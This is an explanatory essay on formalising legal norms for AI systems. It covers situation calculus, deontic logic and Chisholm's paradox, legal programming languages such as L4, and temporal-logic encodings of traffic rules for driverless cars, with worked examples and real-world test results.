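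- A strategy is a combination of actions, possibly with loops and conditions.
- Causation takes the form F(π, s), meaning that s will lead at some later time to a situation in which π is true. If someone is outdoors in s and it is raining there, then F(they are wet, s).
- The expression can(p, π, s) means that some sequence of actions by p, starting in s, would eventually make π true.
- A person knows the combination of a safe if their idea of the combination is the same as the actual one.

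Baturin's idea of knowledge is looser, because it includes statements that are true only with a certain probability. McCarthy and Hayes had considered attaching probabilities to every statement but decided against it, partly because people seldom have the information needed to assign the numbers.

### A car plans a route

Baturin illustrates the vocabulary with a driverless car, in an example that closely resembles a pedestrian's walk to Chestnut Street in the 1969 paper. Suppose a car leaves its depot facing south and has to reach Mill Street. One strategy is to drive three blocks, turn right and continue until a sign says "Mill Street":

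```
n := 0
while n < 3:
    s := result(drive-a-block, s)
    n := n + 1
s := result(turn-right, s)
repeat:
    s := result(drive-a-block, s)
until street-sign(s) = "Mill Street"
```

The computer changes n by writing to its memory, but it can change s only by moving the car. It has to observe the street sign to get the information written on it.

To prove that the strategy works, the program needs two geographical facts: the road runs at least three blocks south, and the street on the right meets Mill Street after a finite number of blocks. It also needs a rule that driving a block takes the car to the next junction if the road is open. If the map shows roadworks just after the turn, the proof fails and the program has to look for another strategy. Baturin wants the car to show that it knows alternative routes and to state how it chooses between them, for instance by time, distance or traffic.

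The language also needs a way to state what each action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes met this problem when they tried to prove that someone who looks up a number in a telephone book can then ring it. They had to add that the person still has the telephone after looking up the number. With n actions and m changeable facts, a program may need mn such statements, so 20 actions and 50 facts could require 1,000. This is the *frame problem*, and researchers have since found compact ways to say that a fact persists unless some action changes it. Legal facts need the same treatment, because a car that turns right is still insured but may have entered a street with a different speed limit.

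Even a correct proof applies only to the program's model of the world. Baturin observes that a "result" is definite only in that model, and gives this as one reason an AI system can cause harm.

### Able and entitled

Baturin limits "can" to one meaning, "be able", because a system that chooses its own actions needs a list of the actions it is able to take. He defines free will for such a system as the ability to make this list and choose from it.

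That meaning is still not precise enough for law. McCarthy and Hayes list three things "can" might mean for a program, and Baturin does not choose between them. In the weakest sense, a suitable strategy exists. In a stronger sense, the program has enough information to check a proof that the strategy works. In the strongest sense, the program's usual search finds the strategy. Suppose a norm requires a car to stop if it can do so safely. If the car's search overlooked a safe manoeuvre, the car could have stopped safely in the weakest sense but not in the strongest, and a court would have to decide which sense the norm uses.

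He loses more by setting aside "be entitled". McCarthy and Hayes admit that their definition does not cover a sentence like "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". The speaker is physically able to leave, and in most legal uses of "cannot" the person is also able to do the act. A car is able to cross a solid white line, so a planner that represents only ability will list routes across the line, perhaps first if they are shortest. Conversely, a car may be entitled to use a road that a fallen tree has blocked.

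Baturin says that developers could restore the other meanings of "can" through the gradation of contexts. Context can help a reader decide which meaning a speaker intends, but the car at the white line needs both meanings at once, because it has to conclude that it is able to cross the line but is not entitled to.

An account of duty would supply the missing distinction. Baturin mentions "modal operators" once, among the symbols that statements would use, but does not develop them, even though his "normative block" would depend on them.

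### What follows when someone breaks a duty

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, writes the deontic operators as O p for "p is obligatory", P p for "p is permitted" and F p for "p is forbidden" (this F has nothing to do with the one for causation). Only one of them has to be basic:

F p = O ¬p  P p = ¬O ¬p

Diogo Sasdelli, a researcher in legal informatics, explains the usual interpretation in a survey in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). It relies on *ideal worlds*, possible worlds in which nobody breaks a norm. O p ("p is obligatory") is true if p is true in every ideal world, and P p ("p is permitted") is true if p is true in at least one. The simplest system of this kind, *standard deontic logic*, rules out conflicting duties, so O p and O ¬p cannot both be true. It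 does not include the principle "if O p, then p", because people do not always do what they ought to.

The operators are needed to distinguish what a rule forbids from what does not happen. Sasdelli uses several logics to encode the German traffic sign for a continuous line, which drivers must not cross. In plain propositional logic, "must not cross" has the same truth value as "does not cross". A driver who crosses therefore produces a contradiction, which makes the encoding useless.

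Standard deontic logic avoids that result but has odd consequences of its own. For example, "you ought to deliver the letter" implies "you ought to deliver the letter or burn it". Burning the letter satisfies this second duty, so a machine that treated every derived duty as a goal might burn a letter it had failed to deliver.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a more serious problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives his example in four sentences, with g for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming":

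```
1.  O g           Jones ought to go.
2.  O(g → t)      It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them.
3.  ¬g → O ¬t     If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them.
4.  ¬g            He doesn't go.
```

In English these sentences are consistent. In standard deontic logic, lines 1 and 2 imply O t, since Jones goes and tells his neighbours in every ideal world. Lines 3 and 4 imply O ¬t. Jones therefore ought to tell them and ought not to tell them, which is a contradiction in this logic.

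Rewriting line 2 or line 3 removes the contradiction but makes the rewritten line redundant, although both lines add something in English. If line 2 becomes g → O t, it follows from line 4, because this logic counts any conditional with a false condition as true. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains this problem with a similar example about a broken promise.

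Line 3 expresses a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that arises when someone breaks another duty. Law has many of these. For example, people who return library books late must pay a fine, and companies that sell dangerous products must recall them. Standard deontic logic handles such duties badly because it considers only ideal worlds, in which nobody returns a book late. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives this explanation and concludes that a logic needs several levels below the ideal, so that breaking a duty and making amends ranks above breaking it and doing nothing.

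An example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, about the rules of a housing estate, shows how ranking works. There should be no dogs. If there are no dogs, there should be no warning signs, and if there is a dog, there should be a sign. The rules suggest this order:

no dog, no sign > dog and sign > dog, no sign

Now let O(q/p) mean that q is true in all the best worlds in which p is true. The best worlds overall contain no dogs, so there ought to be no dogs. The best worlds that contain a dog also contain a sign, so given a dog, there ought to be a sign. The two duties no longer contradict each other.

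A simpler language is enough for many legal examples, because the duties apply at different times. Someone who promised to help on Friday and didn't must apologise on Saturday, and adding dates to the two duties separates them. But dates alone will not handle every case, because the dog and the sign are there at the same time.

Ranking leaves open when a conditional duty becomes an actual one. If this happened whenever the condition was true, a man who is going to kill his mother would acquire a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still decide not to kill her. If a true condition were never enough, nobody would have to put up the warning sign. A common compromise, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, applies the duty only once its condition is true and nobody can change that. This is sensible for machines too, since a robot that predicts it will block a dropped kerb should try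 to avoid doing so before it plans how to make amends.

Catharine Saint-Croix and Richmond Thomason argue that Chisholm's paradox has resisted solution because it combines several problems, including how unconditional duties depend on context and how to formalise conditional ones. If they are right, the designers of an object legal language will probably need several formal devices.

### Telling an exception from a breach

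A legal language also has to deal with duties that conflict. Consider three invented norms for delivery robots:

a. A robot must stay off the carriageway.

b. If the pavement is closed, a robot must use the carriageway.

c. If a robot is on the carriageway, it must keep to the left edge.

Norm b is an exception to a, so a robot that uses the road because the pavement is closed has done nothing wrong. Norm c limits the damage when a robot breaks a. But both b and c require the robot to be somewhere on the road, and both have more specific conditions than a. If a program always applies the more specific norm when two conflict, c will cancel a, and any robot that strays into the road will be acting lawfully as long as it keeps left.

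Tan (2013), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, warns that the preference for specific rules, which suits ordinary defeasible reasoning, can interfere with the possibility of breaking a norm. The examples in *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) include both patterns. "Do not kill Fido" no longer applies if the dog is attacking a child, but "do not kill" still applies alongside the more specific rule "if you kill someone, kill her gently".

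Logicians therefore try to distinguish overridden duties from violated ones. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) treats one duty as overriding another only if, among other conditions, the fixed facts make it impossible to fulfil both. It also defines V(w), the set of all duties violated in a world w. In a legal application, officials would use that set to identify which breaches to pursue.

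*Defeasible deontic logic*, which combines deontic operators with defeasible rules, offers another way to encode repair. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo add an operator, ⊗, that means roughly "failing which". A norm about dropped kerbs might look like this:

```
r1:  on the pavement  ⇒  O(keep kerbs clear) ⊗ O(move away) ⊗ O(pay £50)
r2:  told to stay     ⇒  P(block the kerb)

priority:  r2 > r1
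```

The priority works as it does in Lawsky's tax rules, so r2 overrides r1 when both apply. The chain in r1 is new. If somebody breaks one duty, the next one takes effect. A robot blocking a kerb on an emergency worker's orders falls under r2, so it commits no breach and nobody owes £50. Without such orders, the robot has broken r1 and must move away, and if it doesn't, the duty to pay takes effect.

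The logic works once someone has classified the norms. Norms b and c above have the same grammatical form, and a reader tells them apart by their purpose. If the person encoding the law mistakes a remedy for an exception, the encoded version will permit an act that the law makes an offence.

### Deadlines, claims, powers and sensors

The formula "O(the robot moves away)" leaves out several things that a legal duty usually includes, such as when it applies. Some duties require a single act before a deadline, such as moving the robot within ten minutes, while others apply continuously, such as keeping below 6 km/h. The language also has to record whether a duty still applies after its deadline. Somebody who has paid a fine for a late library book still has to return the book, but a caterer who misses a wedding doesn't have to turn up the following week.

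The formula also doesn't identify who owes the duty or to whom. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations, and he sorted them into pairs. If A has a *claim* against B, B owes A a *duty*. If A has a *privilege* to do something, A is free to do it and B has no claim that A refrain. If A has a *power* to change B's legal position, B has a *liability* to have it changed. If A has an *immunity* from such a change by B, B has a *disability*, or lack of power to make it.

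These pairs matter in practice. If a robot's operator owes the council a £50 fine, the council can demand the money or waive it, but a passer-by can do neither. An encoding that records only "O(the fine is paid)" doesn't show the council whom to bill.

Powers add another legal meaning of "can", different from both ability and permission. People who try to use a power they lack usually commit no offence, but their act has no legal effect. For example, Vietnamese inheritance law, which Nguyen and colleagues encode as a tree of yes-or-no questions in the same workshop volume, distinguishes between people under 15, people aged 15 to 18 and adults in determining who has the capacity to make a will. A twelve-year-old may be able to write a will but lack the legal power to make one.

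Baturin's proposal especially needs a way to express powers, because his language-guided system would accept a goal from anyone who knows the object language. Knowing the language is a poor test of authority, since a thief could learn it too. The robot has to tell whether an instruction comes from its operator, a police officer or a stranger, and it has to know which norms each of them may change. A council might have the power to close a pavement but not to raise the robot's speed limit.

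Legal terms also have to connect with what the machine detects. A camera system may report an upright shape, 1.7 metres tall, moving at walking pace beside two wheels. To decide whether a norm about pedestrians applies, the system needs a rule that states whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. Westhofen and colleagues, engineers at the German Aerospace Center who formalised part of Germany's road traffic law, call the general difficulty the *congruence problem*. The legal meaning of a traffic rule and the meaning built into the vehicle have to be the same. If they differ, the vehicle can apply the pedestrian norm to the wrong objects even when its logic is flawless.

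### Four languages for stating duties

Several existing languages have some of the features on this list. LegalRuleML, which the standards body OASIS adopted in 2021, is based on XML, a general system for labelling the parts of a document. Researchers in Amsterdam built eFLINT around Hohfeld's relations. L4 comes from Singapore Management University and a local company, Legalese. Robert Kowalski, who led the group that encoded the British Nationality Act, designed Logical English as a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into a logic program.

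| | What it can express | Who can read it | Does it run? | State of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalRuleML | Duties, permissions, prohibitions, exceptions, remedies, periods of validity and rival interpretations | People who know XML; most lawyers would need an editing tool | Only after other software translates it for a reasoning program | Published standard, used mainly in research |
| eFLINT | Facts, actions, powers, and duties with a holder and a claimant | Programmers, and lawyers with training | Yes; it updates the facts and duties after each action | Research language with prototypes, notably for data sharing |
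| L4 | Definitions, duties, permissions, deadlines, and the consequences of compliance and breach | Lawyers with some training | Yes | Open-source language still in development |
| Logical English | Definitions, conditions, exceptions and events; duties mostly as ordinary statements | Most readers of English, though writing it takes practice | Yes, as a logic program | Research prototypes for legislation and financial contracts |

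None of the four languages has everything Baturin wants. They can state what a robot's operator must do, but none was designed to combine those duties with a plan for driving through a city. The same is true of Catala, which focuses on calculations and exceptions. Libal (2023), in *Legal linguistic templates and the tension between legal knowledge representation and reasoning*, also reports that systems pairing a rich legal language with a reasoning program have had little commercial success.

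### One norm, line by line

L4 suits a short norm with an exception and a remedy. Suppose a council makes this rule:

> If a delivery robot blocks a dropped kerb, its operator must remove the robot within ten minutes, unless an emergency worker has told it to stay. An operator who fails to do so must pay the council £50 within 28 days.

The following sketch uses L4's keywords in a simplified layout and omits the declarations that a working program would need:

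```
1   IF      the robot blocks a dropped kerb
2   UNLESS  an emergency worker has told it to stay
3   PARTY   the operator
4   MUST    remove the robot
5   WITHIN  10 minutes
6   HENCE   FULFILLED
7   LEST    PARTY   the operator
8           MUST    pay the council £50
9           WITHIN  28 days
10          HENCE   FULFILLED
11          LEST    BREACH
```

Line 1 contains the condition and line 2 the exception. Lines 3 and 4 place the duty on the operator rather than the robot, so the robot's software would need a further instruction to move or call for help. Line 5 sets a deadline. "HENCE" in line 6 introduces what follows if the operator complies, which here is nothing more. "LEST" in line 7 introduces the consequence of failing to comply, so L4, unlike ordinary code, has a proper place for the legal "otherwise". Lines 8 to 10 impose the payment and end the matter once the operator has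 paid. If the operator doesn't pay, line 11 records a breach for someone to enforce.

The sketch mistakenly lets an operator who pays the £50 reach "FULFILLED" in line 10 even if the robot is still blocking the kerb. The council almost certainly meant the operator to still have to remove the robot, so the encoder would have to add that duty to the second half. The prose also leaves unclear whether the ten minutes start when the robot stops or when the operator finds out, and someone has to decide before the program can run.

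### Small languages and rich ones

The kerb norm supports the warning from Stepulyonok, the programmer Baturin cites, that rules are clumsy to write in a language that is too small. In a language with only "if", "and" and "not", the encoder would need separate rules to start the clock, detect that it had run out, record the breach, create the debt and start a second clock. Every other norm with a deadline would need similar rules. A lawyer checking hundreds of these rules would have trouble seeing which ones belonged together.

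Rich languages have a limitation that more programming cannot remove. Propositional logic is *decidable*, meaning that a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows. First-order logic, which adds statements about "all" and "some" objects, has no such procedure. Sasdelli notes that no algorithm can even generate all the truths of higher-order logic, which also makes general statements about properties. Baturin wants to describe a car's knowledge in predicate logic, where an answer is not guaranteed. Designers can restore the guarantee by limiting the language, for instance to a fixed list of objects, and a robot on a busy pavement would probably need such limits to get its answers in time.

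Libal describes the same tension using three requirements from Tom Routen and Trevor Bench-Capon. A legal formalism should represent the legislation faithfully, let a machine draw all the relevant conclusions, and be easy to check and maintain. In his view, no current system meets more than one of these requirements. Programming languages are good at drawing conclusions, but translating a statute into code takes it further from the original text and makes it harder for a lawyer to check. General formats such as the one behind DAPRECO, a formal version of Europe's data protection regulation, stay closer to the text but are harder to reason with. His verdict may be too harsh, since he was introducing his own tool and, when the article was published, had not yet run the experiment he planned to compare it with others.

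Lawyers and machines need not use the same language, so the choice is also less stark than Stepulyonok's warning suggests. Lawyers could write norms in a fairly rich language, and a compiler could translate them into a smaller one for the machine, much as Logical English is translated into a logic program. The translation can introduce errors, but both languages would have exact definitions, so programmers could try to prove that it preserves every conclusion. Such a proof would establish the homomorphism Baturin hoped for, at least between the two formal languages. Nobody can prove the same about the earlier step from the council's prose to the first formal version, because the prose has no exact definition.

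## How is a traffic rule written for a driverless car?

People have encoded law for AI systems more often in driving than in any other field. Traffic rules are fairly short and concrete, and a car can measure many of the things they mention, such as speeds and gaps. Baturin's main example is also driving, but the regulations he examined deal mostly with who is in charge of the vehicle.

In October 2022 the Russian government approved a programme for driverless lorries on the M-11 Neva, the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. Some of the vehicles have a test driver in the driving seat. Others drive themselves under a controller's supervision, with a test engineer on board. Baturin finds four variables in the text:

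- whether a human, the automatic system or both do the driving
- whether a human or the system watches the road
- whether a human can override the system
- whether the system can operate in all traffic conditions or only in some

Control can pass immediately, after a delay or through the controller. For example, the programme requires a test driver to take over "instantly" to prevent an accident, but it doesn't define "instantly" in seconds.

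Baturin notes that the text leaves other questions open, including whether the test driver must keep a hand on the wheel, whether someone in the passenger seat can stay alert enough to step in, and whether the system will cope with smoke, strong wind or a slippery road. He also asks how safe the vehicle and its driver should be together. Requiring them to match an experienced driver in every imaginable manoeuvre will delay driverless vehicles and make them more expensive, but a lower requirement will lead to deaths and reduce public confidence.

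One clause forbids third parties to interfere with the driving system unless the system's operating algorithm provides for it, so whoever writes the algorithm decides how wide the exception to the law is.

Eight Russian state standards (GOSTs) took effect on 1 January 2023. One defines terms, and six set test requirements for algorithms that detect obstacles, recognise signs, reconstruct junctions, track lanes and road edges, predict what other road users will do, and merge sensor data. The eighth covers uses and subsystems, and mentions a standardised language for describing traffic scenarios. Baturin expects the standards to supply vocabulary for an object legal language. The standards could help a lorry recognise a give-way sign, but the lorry would still need a rule for what counts as giving way.

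### The safe distance

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, generally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. It also forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. The section gives no distance in metres.

In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich encoded this section and other German motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They first collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, then restated each rule in more exact prose that lawyers could check even if they could not read the logic. Next they defined the terms a computer would have to evaluate, such as "in the same lane", and then wrote the formulas.

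The distance itself comes from school physics. A car that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a covers v²/2a before it stops. The rear car also covers some ground before its driver, or its computer, reacts. It will stop in time if its total stopping distance is shorter than the front car's stopping distance plus the gap between them. With r for the rear car, f for the front car and t for the reaction time, the gap must therefore exceed:

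d = vᵣt + vᵣ²/2aᵣ − v_f²/2a_f

Suppose the rear car is doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the front car 20 m/s (72 km/h). Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car reacts in half a second:

```
reaction:            30 × 0.5         =  15.00 m
rear car brakes:     30² / (2 × 8)    =  56.25 m
front car brakes:    20² / (2 × 8)    =  25.00 m

safe distance:       15 + 56.25 − 25  =  46.25 m
```

None of these braking rates or reaction times comes from the statute. Maierhofer and colleagues had to choose their own, along with several definitions:

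| What section 4(1) leaves open | The encoding's answer |
|---|---|
| How quickly the rear car reacts | In 0.3 seconds |
| How hard each vehicle can brake | 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the one ahead |
| What "suddenly" means | The vehicle ahead brakes at full strength; it does not hit something and stop dead |
| Which vehicles count | Every vehicle ahead in the same lane and within sensor range |
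| When two vehicles share a lane | When each has some part of its body in it |
| Which cases "generally" leaves out | The first three seconds after another vehicle starts to cut in |

Their values reduce the safe distance in the example from 46.25 m to about 35 m. When both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), it falls to about 11 m. Germany's official list of fines starts from half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 54 m at that speed, and drivers on a fast road can expect a fine if they leave less than half of that, or 27 m. A driverless car could therefore satisfy the formula at a distance that would get a human driver fined. Its faster reactions may justify the shorter gap, but that is for a court or a legislature to decide, and the encoders had to decide it before either had.

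The formula relies on the assumption that the front vehicle brakes harder, because it compares only the places where the two vehicles stop. If the rear car has the better brakes, they can collide before then. Suppose the rear car is doing 30 m/s, brakes at 10 m/s² and reacts instantly, while the front car is doing 20 m/s and brakes at only 5 m/s². Their stopping distances are 45 m and 40 m, so the formula gives a safe gap of 5 m. But the rear car is faster for the first two seconds, long enough to close a gap of 10 m, so it hits the front car.

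### Rules about time

The formula covers a single instant, but the duty lasts for the whole drive. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore use *metric temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always" (abbreviated G) means at every moment from now on, "eventually" (F) means at some later moment, "previously" (P) means at the moment just before, and "once" (O) means at some moment in the past. The encoder can attach a period in seconds to an operator. F, P and O here are unrelated to the deontic operators for "forbidden", "permitted" and "obligatory".

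Written mostly in words, the rule on safe distance looks like this, with "ego" for the car that has to obey it:

```
always (
   if    the other vehicle is in ego's lane
   and   the other vehicle is in front of ego
   and   not once, in the last 3 seconds,
             ( it was cutting in  and  previously it was not )
   then  gap > safe distance
)
```

Under the third condition, ego does not break the rule just because another vehicle has cut in ahead of it. The words "and previously it was not" identify the moment when the other vehicle began to cut in. Without them, a vehicle that straddled two lanes for a minute would suspend ego's duty for the whole minute.

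The formula is slightly weaker than the prose version the group wrote for lawyers. The prose requires ego to restore the safe distance within three seconds, while the formula suspends the duty to keep a safe distance for those three seconds. Ego could at first accelerate towards the intruder and still comply, as long as the gap was large enough when the three seconds ended.

There is no deontic operator here either. The formula describes a drive in which nobody breaks the rule, and a separate program, the monitor, compares the formula with what the car did and reports a breach if the two differ. This works well for checking, but because of the word "always", a lapse of a tenth of a second makes the formula false for the whole drive, just as a minute of tailgating would. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) describes other encodings in *signal temporal logic*, which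 can also measure how far a car is from breaking a rule, or how badly it has broken one.

The ban on hard braking proved harder to encode. When no vehicle is ahead in the lane, the group's definition counts any braking above 2 m/s² as unnecessary, so a car that brakes sharply for a deer on an empty motorway breaks the encoded rule. The published definition also contains a logical slip. It says that braking is unnecessary exactly when "if the car is slowing down, then" one of two conditions holds. As in Chisholm's example, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so a car that is not slowing down would count as braking unnecessarily. Replacing the "if" with an "and" would fix this. The group's software evidently did not apply the definition as published, because about 95% of the cars they tested passed.

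### Testing the rules on real traffic

Those cars came from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds. About 63% kept the safe distance throughout and 78% obeyed the speed rules, but only 37% obeyed every rule in the test.

The distance test was lenient because it assumed that human drivers react in 0.3 seconds, as a computer would. With a more realistic reaction time, even more of them would have failed. But the test was also strict, because it counted any momentary lapse. A driverless car that obeys the formula will therefore share the road with many people who don't. The recordings alone are not enough to tell whether most people drive illegally or the encoding is stricter than the law as police and courts apply it.

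The rules on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane in a traffic jam all scored 100%. That is weak evidence that the encodings are right, because nobody in the recordings stopped, reversed or got stuck in a jam. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) deals with this problem by generating encounters in which the car has to make a decision in order to comply with a sign. It adds executable rules for 34 traffic signs, each with an automatic checker, to a driving simulator.

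Later work builds on these encodings. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff's *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* encodes the German rules for junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the safe-distance rule to check driving decisions that a language model proposes.

An example from China shows how an encoding can change the kind of norm it represents. Chinese law permits drivers to turn right at a red light if they do not get in the way of other vehicles or pedestrians. *ROMAN* (2026), a system for testing driving software, illustrates its method with an earlier encoding of this rule in signal temporal logic. In outline:

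```
if    the light is red
and   the car is turning right
and   no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead
and   the stop line or junction is near
then  eventually, within a set limit, the car's speed exceeds a threshold
```

The formula requires the car to go, whereas the law only permits it, so a cautious car that waits for green breaks the formula. The formula also fails to protect the pedestrians. If someone is on the crossing, the third condition is false, so a car that turns anyway does not break the formula, and a tester would need another formula to catch the violation.

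Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, think that writing such formulas by hand takes too much expert labour, at the start and whenever the law changes. They had a language model match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to a catalogue of road features and derive what a car must and must not do. The wording of the derived duties scored 0.73 out of 1 for overlap with answers written by people, against 0.36 for the best of the usual methods. This is a large improvement, but a car could not safely rely on the derived duties unless they were checked.

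Jian and colleagues also built a monitor into cars at a national competition in China, where 20 driving systems from research institutions drove on real roads among simulated vehicles. 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians on marked crossings. The organisers had designed the 15 test situations to provoke violations, so these are not rates for ordinary driving. They suspect that many of the systems treat other road users only as physical objects to avoid and have no way to represent who has priority.

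### A stopped school bus

Commercial fleets break traffic law too. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an investigation (PE25-013) into how Waymo's driverless taxis behaved around school buses. It followed a report that a Waymo taxi in Atlanta had stopped beside a bus as children were getting off, then driven around the front of it while the lights were still flashing. Before the end of the year Waymo filed a recall (25E-084), which for a driverless fleet means changing the software. Jian and colleagues cite the investigation and the recall as examples of regulation that follows incidents instead of preventing them.

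This law is about as close to a fixed rule as traffic law gets. To write it in temporal logic, an encoder needs one more operator, "until":

```
always (
   if    the car has stopped for a school bus with its signals on
   then  ( the car stays still  until  the signals are off )
)
```

The taxi in Atlanta did stop, so it would have satisfied a formula that said only "eventually the car stops", but it moved again too soon. According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), people who encode traffic rules mostly use "always", while "eventually" and "until" are more common in descriptions of dangerous situations. A duty to stay stopped also needs "until".

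*No More Traffic Tickets*, by Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, claims that designers can fully control whether an automated vehicle complies with traffic rules, unless other road users break them. This is plausible if someone has encoded the rules correctly and the car perceives its surroundings correctly. A monitor with the formula above would have stopped the taxi only if the taxi's sensors had detected that the bus's signals were still on.

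### Following the rules is not always enough

Henry Prakken, a computer scientist who works on legal reasoning, studied Dutch traffic law to find out what a fully driverless car would need. *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017) concluded that such a car should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed". Human drivers treat the law as one consideration among several, and sometimes do things that are illegal but socially acceptable, such as keeping up with a queue of cars slightly above the limit, or crossing a line to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. The designer of a driverless car still has to find out what the law requires.

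The Dutch rules often conflict, but most of the conflicts have an official solution. Traffic signs take priority over general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and a police officer's directions over both. Prakken suggests encoding the rules with these priorities first, so that the encoding follows the statute, and then having software convert it into rules with explicit exceptions. A simplified result for the duty to keep right would be:

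```
keep right   if  on a public road  and  no exception applies
exception    if  on a motorway in a traffic jam
exception    if  an official directs the driver elsewhere
```

A designer can then link a feature of the car, such as a policy of choosing the fastest lane in a jam, to the rule that allows it.

Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act is hard to formalise this way. It forbids anyone to cause danger on the road or impede traffic, and it overrides every more specific rule, so nobody can list all its exceptions in advance. A car can't comply just by being extremely cautious, because a slow car impedes others. Prakken gives the example of a Google car that Californian police stopped for doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a queue behind it. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety.

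Many other rules are clear to people but require common sense from a machine. Dutch road users must not cut through a military column or a motorised funeral procession, and they must give way to people who move with difficulty, so a driverless car has to recognise all of these. When Prakken was writing, Google's car reportedly detected pedestrians as moving columns of pixels. It could avoid hitting a police officer but might not recognise that the officer was waving at it to stop.

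The owner of a car that obeys every traffic rule can still be liable for a collision. *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rizaldi and Althoff, 2015) argued that nobody could hold a vehicle responsible for a collision if engineers could prove that it always satisfied the rules. Under Dutch law, however, the owner of a motor vehicle that hits a pedestrian or cyclist is liable unless the accident was due to *force majeure*, and courts rarely accept that defence. A technical fault does not qualify, and neither does a cyclist who rides without lights or fails to give way. Drivers have to anticipate such mistakes, and so would a driverless car.

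Prakken thinks that a car's designers need only a policy that keeps it within a vague term's meaning, so the car does not have to understand every such term in full. He proposes that government, industry and perhaps insurers agree on these policies. A fixed following distance could be one, if they set it high enough to satisfy any reasonable reading of the law. The Munich group's 11 m at motorway speed would probably be too short.

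### One car and several sets of rules

A driverless car needs a different set of rules as soon as it crosses a border. Qiu, Lu and Schafer note in *Formalisation Memories* (2024) that a German driver soon gets used to driving on the left in Britain, but a program that reasons from one set of rules cannot simply add a second set that contradicts it. The same problem arises within countries. In most of New York State, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City they may not unless a sign allows it. A car can store a separate encoding of the rules for each place and switch at the boundary. That should work for speed limits and turns on red, but it is harder where two countries' rules use similar words that their courts interpret differently.

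Manufacturers can also encode the same rule in different ways, as programmers have done even with a plain speed limit. Rule 152 of the UK's Highway Code asks drivers to slow down and take care wherever they can expect "pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars". In logic, "and" requires all three, so a car programmed that way could speed past children playing between parked cars as long as there were no cyclists. The drafters obviously meant "or", but Qiu and colleagues argue that a manufacturer could defend "and", since courts read ambiguous criminal rules in favour of the accused.

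That defence looks weak here, because the rule says "should". In Britain, breaking a "should" rule in the Highway Code is not an offence in itself, though a court may take it into account. Qiu and colleagues change "should" to "must" when they restate the rule for encoding, so they have made a legal choice.

They fear that cars with different encodings of a rule will collide, because a car cannot infer how another car has interpreted the rule the way a human driver might. They don't test this, and driverless cars already predict other vehicles' movements without knowing the reasons for them. Even without collisions, each manufacturer would be deciding a point of law without the authority to do so, which is Lawsky's worry about tax software.

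Qiu and colleagues propose a *formalisation memory*, modelled on the databases translators keep of sentences and their earlier translations. It would store pieces of legal text with their encodings, including rival versions and the reasons for them. Developers could still choose freely, but they would know the alternatives and arguably have to explain why they departed from them. Qiu and colleagues consider this more realistic than an official encoding, because standards bodies lack the expertise to write one and governments lack the will to harmonise their traffic laws any further. A shared library could also spread a mistake to everyone who uses it, an objection they report against a similar proposal for standard clauses in legislation.

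### The careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a standard instead of a formula. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Nobody can calculate that level of safety from two speeds and a braking rate. A careful driver doing 30 m/s behind a car doing 20 m/s will probably slow down long before the gap shrinks to 46.25 m, and will leave more room if the driver in front seems lost.

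The phrase rules out a car that only matches the average driver, because that average includes people who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. Prakken finds that Dutch courts set a higher standard in collisions between motor vehicles, where only a "perfect driver" can fully escape liability.

The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A British regulator could therefore authorise a vehicle that occasionally breaks a rule, once somebody has decided how often is acceptable. The Munich group's formula is stricter because it uses "always", so one breach in a million kilometres makes it false.

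In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. It also began collecting evidence on how to write the safety principles. Formulas could help to apply them. For example, a manufacturer might show that its cars almost never come closer than the calculated distance. But a car driving through fog still needs exact values for its speed and the gap it keeps, and the manufacturer's engineers will be the first to decide what a careful and competent driver would do.

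## What happens when programmers and lawyers turn a law into code?

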